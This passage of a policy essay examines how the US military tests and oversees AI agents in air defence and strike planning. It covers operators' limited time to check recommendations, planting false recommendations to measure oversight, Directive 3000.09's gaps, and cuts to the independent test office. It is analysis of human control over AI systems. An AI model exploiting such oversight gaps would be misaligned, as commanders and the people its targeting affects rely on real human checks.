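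Five seconds is enough to read a label and press a button. Checking the label against a second source, such as the strike aircraft's last reported positions, might take 20 seconds. At that rate, the officer could check three of the 14. If the officer chose them at random, the chance that the aircraft is among them would be 3 in 14, or about 21 per cent. A second officer who checked three others would double that to about 43 per cent.

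The firing mode determines what happens to the unchecked recommendations. If the batteries fire unless an officer objects, they will probably shoot at the aircraft. If they wait for approval and the officer approves only checked recommendations, most of the missiles will reach the port. But the officer would probably approve the rest without checking them, and the record would show that a person had authorised every shot.

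In this raid, the agents set the pace and the officer has to keep up. A force could instead measure how many recommendations an officer can properly check in a minute and design the command post around that number. It would then have to add officers, let fixed rules handle the clearest cases, or use the agents only in smaller raids.

### Planting false recommendations

A force can measure oversight directly. Testers put ordinary crews through simulated raids and replace some of the agents' recommendations with false ones, such as an order to fire at a friendly aircraft. They record how many the crews reject. They also have to count how many correct recommendations the crews reject, because an officer who refused everything would catch every error and leave the port undefended. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

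| | Quiet watch | Mixed raid |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of recommendations | 1 every 3 minutes | 12 a minute |
| Planted false recommendations rejected | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 1% | 4% |

If the agents wrongly recommend firing in 1 case in 100, and officers catch real errors as often as planted ones, officers will approve a wrong recommendation in about 1 case in 1,000 on a quiet watch and 6 in 1,000 during a raid. The claim that "a human approves every engagement" would be true in both situations, but the officers protect against errors much less during the raid. The raid figure is also uncertain, because with 20 rejections out of 50, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent, even if all 50 trials were independent.

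Operators will look harder for errors if they see many of them. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. A test in which every fifth recommendation was false would therefore probably make operators look more alert than they would be in service.

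Keeping planted errors rare makes the test long. At 1 false recommendation in 100, testers would need 5,000 recommendations to plant 50 false ones. On quiet watches, this would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour watches. For mixed raids, testers could run 50 crews through seven raids each, with 14 recommendations per raid and one false recommendation per crew. Using many crews also helps because repeated trials of one crew reveal little about the others.

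The false recommendations should resemble the agents' real mistakes, and some trials should omit a recommendation that the crew needs. Other trials should repeat the situation on the Vincennes, where the system's output was correct and a crew member's report was wrong. Testers would ask the officers afterwards why they rejected each recommendation, since an officer can be right by luck.

Airports run a similar check during real screening by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A command post could not safely do this with live weapons, because an officer might approve a shot that was planted as a test. It could run the check in training sessions on the same equipment.

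Richard and colleagues consider it essential to measure when operators reject recommendations and to record why. They also note that any assessment of supervision depends on whether the agents' behaviour is stable. Officers cannot learn how far to trust agents whose error rate keeps changing. A force would therefore have to repeat the test after a major change to the agents, even if the officers stayed the same.

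### Better displays and training

Supporters of human supervision can reply that the crews in 1988 and 2003 had poor displays or training, and that both can improve. Some evidence supports this. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a cockpit aid for dealing with ice, with 30 instructor pilots in a simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while the other saw a constantly updated display of its confidence level. The second group had fewer stalls and more often changed their response when the first one did not work.

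For the coastal raid, a display could mark every recommendation aimed at a track near a recorded return corridor. If it marked four of the 14, including the one aimed at the friendly aircraft, an officer with time for three checks would have a 75 per cent chance of checking that one, instead of 21 per cent. Like the runtime constraint, this works only if the display takes the corridor from the strike officer's record.

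Richard and colleagues report that making automated systems more transparent tends to improve operators' awareness and performance, but some designs add to their mental load. Explanations can also increase over-reliance by making a recommendation seem more plausible. An agent that writes three fluent sentences on why a track is hostile may persuade an officer more than one that shows "no transponder reply, no second source", although the shorter message gives the officer more to check.

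Training can also help operators catch errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had experienced failures of an automated aid during training checked it more carefully afterwards, though this did not eliminate the risk. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop program that gives less experienced crews practice in complex decisions. Such programs are an inexpensive way to show crews many rare cases, but soldiers who do well on them may still perform badly at the end of a long watch.

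Whether operators catch errors also depends on how their service uses the technology. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use similar tools in very different ways. Changing what commanders reward takes longer than buying a better display.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley reports that after the 2003 losses the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, trained crews on comparable situations, and taught them to question the software's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley still accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high degree of automation, because people who tried to control every shot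 would be overwhelmed.

Operators would find it harder to build up the necessary experience with AI agents. Patriot crews could spend years learning where one system tended to go wrong. If a force replaced the language model every few months, its officers would have to learn the agents' typical mistakes again each time.

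## Who does the testing and whether they are able to

Testers need skill to plant false recommendations, replay old raids and keep a frozen copy of the agents, and they must be free to report a bad result. In the United States, several organisations share this work.

Companies build the agents. Palantir and Lumbra build those for Agent Network, a project led by the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office. While the software is still changing, programme offices and their contractors do most of the testing, with advice from an office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Each service also has its own operational testers who do not answer to the programme, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

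Above them is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office issued the 2024 manual that excludes generative AI. According to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, including the Sergeant York air defence system. The office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and tells Congress and the defence secretary whether the tests were adequate and whether the systems work. Acquisition officials and commanders can field a system despite a poor report.

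GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, describes the Super Intelligence Office under its old name, CDAO. The office had the main responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the Pentagon and for overseeing whether the Pentagon used it responsibly. One of its divisions had to build trust through testing and monitoring while removing policy barriers. These jobs can support each other, because people adopt a well-tested tool more readily. But the office leads Agent Network and so has a reason to judge it leniently, which makes an outside check more important.

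The Pentagon also keeps reassigning responsibilities. In August 2025 it had CDAO report to the research under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth then ordered the creation of a new manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office 15 months after the August change.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

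The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in 2012 and the current version in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon changes after operational testing, for example through machine learning, they have to test it again.

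The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and rank them first. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

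Applied to the invented command post on the coast, the rules would probably work like this:

| Arrangement | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The agents recommend interceptors, and an officer selects each target | Semi-autonomous, if the agents count as part of the weapon system | No |
| The batteries fire at missiles by themselves while an officer watches and can stop them | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence of a staffed base against a sudden or massed attack | No |
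| An agent chooses launchers and attacks them without asking | Autonomous | Yes |
| The strike planner gives an officer a ranked list of targets | Probably outside the directive, because planning software is not itself a weapon system | No |

The directive's testing rules and senior review therefore do not apply to the strike planner, even if the officer approves nearly everything on its list. The planner still has to meet the Pentagon's general testing rules and the law of armed conflict, but those do not require anyone to measure how often it leaves a hospital's status out of its summary.

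The directive also contains no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It does not settle whether three months of notes in an agent's memory count as a change that requires new tests. Testers would never finish if they had to retest after every such change, but without retesting, agents could become very different from the versions that passed.

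President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of the new version.

Experts disagree about how the directive should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software linking the steps from finding a target to attacking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. An article in Just Security holds that the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The CSIS proposal would bring the strike planner under the testing rules. But nearly all military software, including weather forecasting, feeds into a strike somewhere, so the Pentagon would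 have to decide which software counts. A workable criterion might be whether an error in the software could change which target an officer sees.

### Ten selected uses of AI

GAO's October report is the best public account of how the Pentagon oversees AI in practice. Officials at CDAO, the office responsible for AI, told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the officials thought the true number was probably higher. CDAO therefore lacked a complete list of the systems that should be tested.

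The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, about one use each. The examples ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. The measure was the Pentagon's own set of "Responsible AI" tenets, which it adopted in 2021. EconoTimes gives these answers:

- Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the tenets.
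- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said that someone would.
- Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and six said they had.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the department. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before Agent Network existed, although the case summaries include information up to March 2026. The answers about monitoring are still troubling, because someone who does not know whether a system will be monitored has probably not arranged the fixed baselines and alarms that would reveal drift.

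The office meant to help was understaffed. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including an AI ethicist, and by February 2026 it had filled three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the GAO report at length. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

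A council where the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they faced problems they could have used each other's help with. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both in an email, but neither has a completion date, and GAO lists both as open. Staffing is the better test of the Pentagon's intentions, because agreeing to a charter is easy, while people who can evaluate AI agents are scarce and companies pay them well.

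### The independent test office after the cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated other offices. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that 106 of the 126 had been filled. Military Times (2026) reported that the office also lost all but one of its senior executive posts and that its contractor support had to end within seven days. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and to field good systems faster.

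GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining action officers told the auditors that they had more programmes to assess than before, or programmes in fields they did not know. One gap was in electronic warfare expertise, which matters for AI agents in air defence because jamming is among the conditions that simulators reproduce worst. Stopping a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost secure rooms that its staff need for classified work.

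The action officers have an interest in saying that their office needs more people, but Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term and is now an outsider, also doubted that 30 people could do the job, CBS News reported.

The office also removed about 90 programmes from its oversight list, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them and others because the office judged that they no longer needed oversight. POGO, a watchdog group, puts the number removed at 99. Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025, before the removals, but the office's annual report gives that figure for 30 September, after them. The office is more likely to be right about its own list. If 173 programmes remained, there would be nearly six for each of the office's 30 civilian posts, though some of those posts are administrative and military officers also work there.

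The number of programmes that never reach the oversight list may matter more for AI. The Pentagon has a fast track, called the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that it wants in the field within a few years. In February 2026 the list included 15 of about 110 active fast-track efforts, according to Military Times. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests that the law requires for larger programmes, but they did not name a service that had done so. GAO leaves it to Congress to consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes.

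A low share is not necessarily wrong, because many fast-track programmes are small and an independent office would waste its time on a new truck radio. The share matters less than whether the Pentagon selects programmes by cost or by the damage a failure could do. Selection by cost could miss an agent that passes targets to a hundred headquarters, since it may cost less than one warship.

### What the latest annual report covers

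DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. It has chapters on several command systems, including the Army's integrated air and missile defence system, the Air Force's air operations centre and its Advanced Battle Management System, but none on Maven or NGC2. Maven was not yet a formal acquisition programme, and the first Ivy Sting took place in the last month covered, so the next report will better show whether the office examines them.

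The office judged testing adequate for 16 of the 26 systems whose tests it assessed, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. These proportions are close to the average of the previous nine years, but they do not rule out harm from the cuts, because programmes had planned most of these tests before May 2025. Some programmes got poor marks because they fielded a system early without an operational test, and others because they tested a version unlike the one they fielded.

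The systems did worse than usual on effectiveness and suitability but better on survivability, which is the ability to withstand attack, including cyberattack. Of the systems the office could judge, four of 11 (36 per cent) were operationally effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. Three of 13 (23 per cent) were suitable, meaning reliable, safe and maintainable enough for service, compared with 48 per cent. Six of 12 (50 per cent) were survivable, compared with 30 per cent. With so few systems, chance could explain the differences in effectiveness and survivability, and possibly the one in suitability. In 10 of its 28 system reports, the office could not reach a full verdict because early testing or early fielding had produced too little data. Fielding had not yet generated the missing evidence in these cases, although supporters of testing in use often assume that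 it does.

The overview's discussion of AI mostly describes what testers lack. They need more people who understand software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI systems. The office plans to study how recent job cuts across military testing have affected expertise. It also wants to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, mainly with surveys. Surveys can reveal that an officer felt rushed, but testers would have to plant errors to find out whether the officer would catch a wrong recommendation.

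In its previous annual report, DOT&E wrote that dedicated operational tests are not enough by themselves because software and AI models are so complex, and that testers also need data from the rest of a system's life. In the 2025 report, DOT&E follows this up with plans to build diagnostic tools into software and to use data from contractors' tests and early service.

Two gaps are directly relevant to the coastal example. The office says the Pentagon needs a joint simulation of air defence that connects the sensors, weapons and command networks of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Missile Defense Agency. Funding for a related missile defence simulation ended in 2024. A shortage of simulators had already limited the early tests of Patriot. The Army also no longer has its own fighter aircraft to play the enemy in tests of tracking and identification, so it has to borrow them from other services.

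Supporting even a claim of a 1 per cent failure rate takes hundreds of mixed raids, which nobody can run without a joint simulation. In his June memorandum, Trump asks for plans for a national security AI test range, but only if Congress provides the money.

### Suppliers' models and secret results

Testers of a commercial model depend on its supplier for information about it. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The 2024 manual requires test data that the developers have never seen, but testers cannot check whether recordings of the same raids were in the training data unless the supplier discloses what the model was trained on. If they were, a high score might show only that the model had memorized them.

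However, testers do not need every secret, because they can observe how agents behave without seeing the model's weights or all its training data. For the coastal command post, the most useful rights would be to know exactly which version is running, to keep complete logs, and to continue running the tested version after the supplier has replaced it. A supplier could grant all three without giving away its technology, though the last would cost it money.

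The June memorandum partly secures this by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause was mainly meant to prevent a supplier from cutting off the military, but it also helps testers because an unannounced update can no longer make their results obsolete. The memorandum does not give testers the right to see training data or keep an old version.

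The Pentagon is also poorly placed to learn which contract terms work. Officials there and at three other agencies told GAO they were not ready to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any. GAO gives terms on data rights and testing as examples of what the agencies could have learned from each other.

Secrecy restricts who can use the results. DOT&E publishes a list of what the missile defence system demonstrated, but keeps further findings and recommendations in a classified report. There are good reasons for this, since an enemy who knew which flight path confuses an identification agent would use it. But secrecy can also hinder the military's own work. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where agents that handle targets would run.

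The Pentagon has not made public even the name of Agent Network's tester, though it could publish a good deal about the testing without helping an enemy. It could state how many independent raids the agents went through, who ran them, whether ordinary crews took part and whether DOT&E found the testing adequate. DOT&E already publishes such findings for missiles and ships.

The memorandum also ordered that standard methods for testing national security AI be ready within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials review them before publication "where appropriate", so the methods may exist without having been published.

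### What Congress has asked for

Congress has added requirements through the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a team on AI model assessment and to produce a common framework for assessing models by June 2027, a year after the launch of Agent Network. Because the framework covers AI models in general and not only weapons, it could apply to the strike planner, which the directive probably doesn't cover.

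The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on further proposals in July, which are not binding until both chambers pass them.

GAO also made 13 recommendations for changing general test policy, including that testers help plan a purchase from the start and that users give continuous feedback. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, according to GAO.

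### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including software that only advises, so an equivalent of the coastal strike planner would fall under it. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Projects must assess their ethical risks, and the riskiest need approval from senior officials or ministers. On paper, this closes the gap in the American directive. But requiring tests does not show how well they are done, and JSP 936 gives no error rates for systems in service.

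One of the six principles for military AI that NATO agreed in 2021 commits members to test and assure AI applications throughout their life, within well-defined uses. A revised strategy in 2024 called for testing facilities to be shared across the alliance. The need became more concrete in 2025, when NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters. Members still do most of their own testing, so an allied officer may have to trust software because of tests that another country ran and classified. Shared simulated raids that include allied procedures would let both countries check the software.

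Much less is known about China. In a 2021 position paper, its government called for weapons to remain under human control, and Chinese experts helped draw up the cautious testing practices that CNAS published. For a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that defence experts were worried about technical obstacles to military AI, such as data quality. None of this shows how the Chinese armed forces decide that a system is ready.

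This uncertainty affects the American debate. The June memorandum says that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offers no evidence. China may field agents sooner if that is true, and also suffer more failures. But if Chinese commanders are as worried as the journal articles suggest, the United States may have more time for testing than Hegseth's talk of a race implies.

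### Testing by the units themselves

Some people who want better testing doubt that a larger central office would provide it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, says the military used to update software in large blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of tests. AI may need updates within hours or days, especially when an enemy is trying to corrupt it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he says he does not think every update should go back to a central facility "in the heat of war", and suggests training some people in each unit to test AI.

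Units have advantages as testers. The crew on the coast knows that fog produces false echoes on one radar and that fishing patrols come from the south. Operators also notice things that engineers miss. Josh Wallin of CNAS describes a dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in simulation. In a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because they were alarmed by the novel manoeuvres that had impressed its developers. Wallin also worries that the Pentagon will treat all AI alike and delay a personnel tool with tests designed for weapons.

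But a unit sees few raids and may share its commander's wish to keep a popular tool. Shanahan warns that competition with China could lead the military to test too little and discover faults in battle. One unit's record is also too small to rule out rare failures. If 20 command posts each run 30 different raids without a failure, each can rule out only a failure rate above about 10 per cent. Together, their 600 clean runs can rule out a rate above 0.5 per cent, if they all use the same version of the agents and count failures the same way.

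Somebody has to write those common rules, keep some test raids hidden from the developers and collect the results. A common evaluation system, like the one the Pentagon requested in March 2026, could do much of this without every update having to go to Washington. It would also let a post on one coast learn of a fault the same day a post on another coast found it.

An experiment could show how to divide testing between military units and a central team. The Pentagon could take 40 updates to the same agents and plant a known fault in half of them, such as a tendency to follow outdated corridors. Trained testers in several units and a central team would examine all 40 without knowing which were faulty. The organisers would count the faults each group found, the sound updates it rejected and the days it took.

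If the units found nearly as many faults in a tenth of the time, they should test routine updates themselves. If they missed the faults that appear only when several systems interact, a central team should test any update that affects those interactions. The Pentagon would also need to record how long updates now wait for testing and how long they wait for contracts, security approval or a free network connection. Hegseth's strategy lists testing as one of several blockers but does not give its share of the delay.
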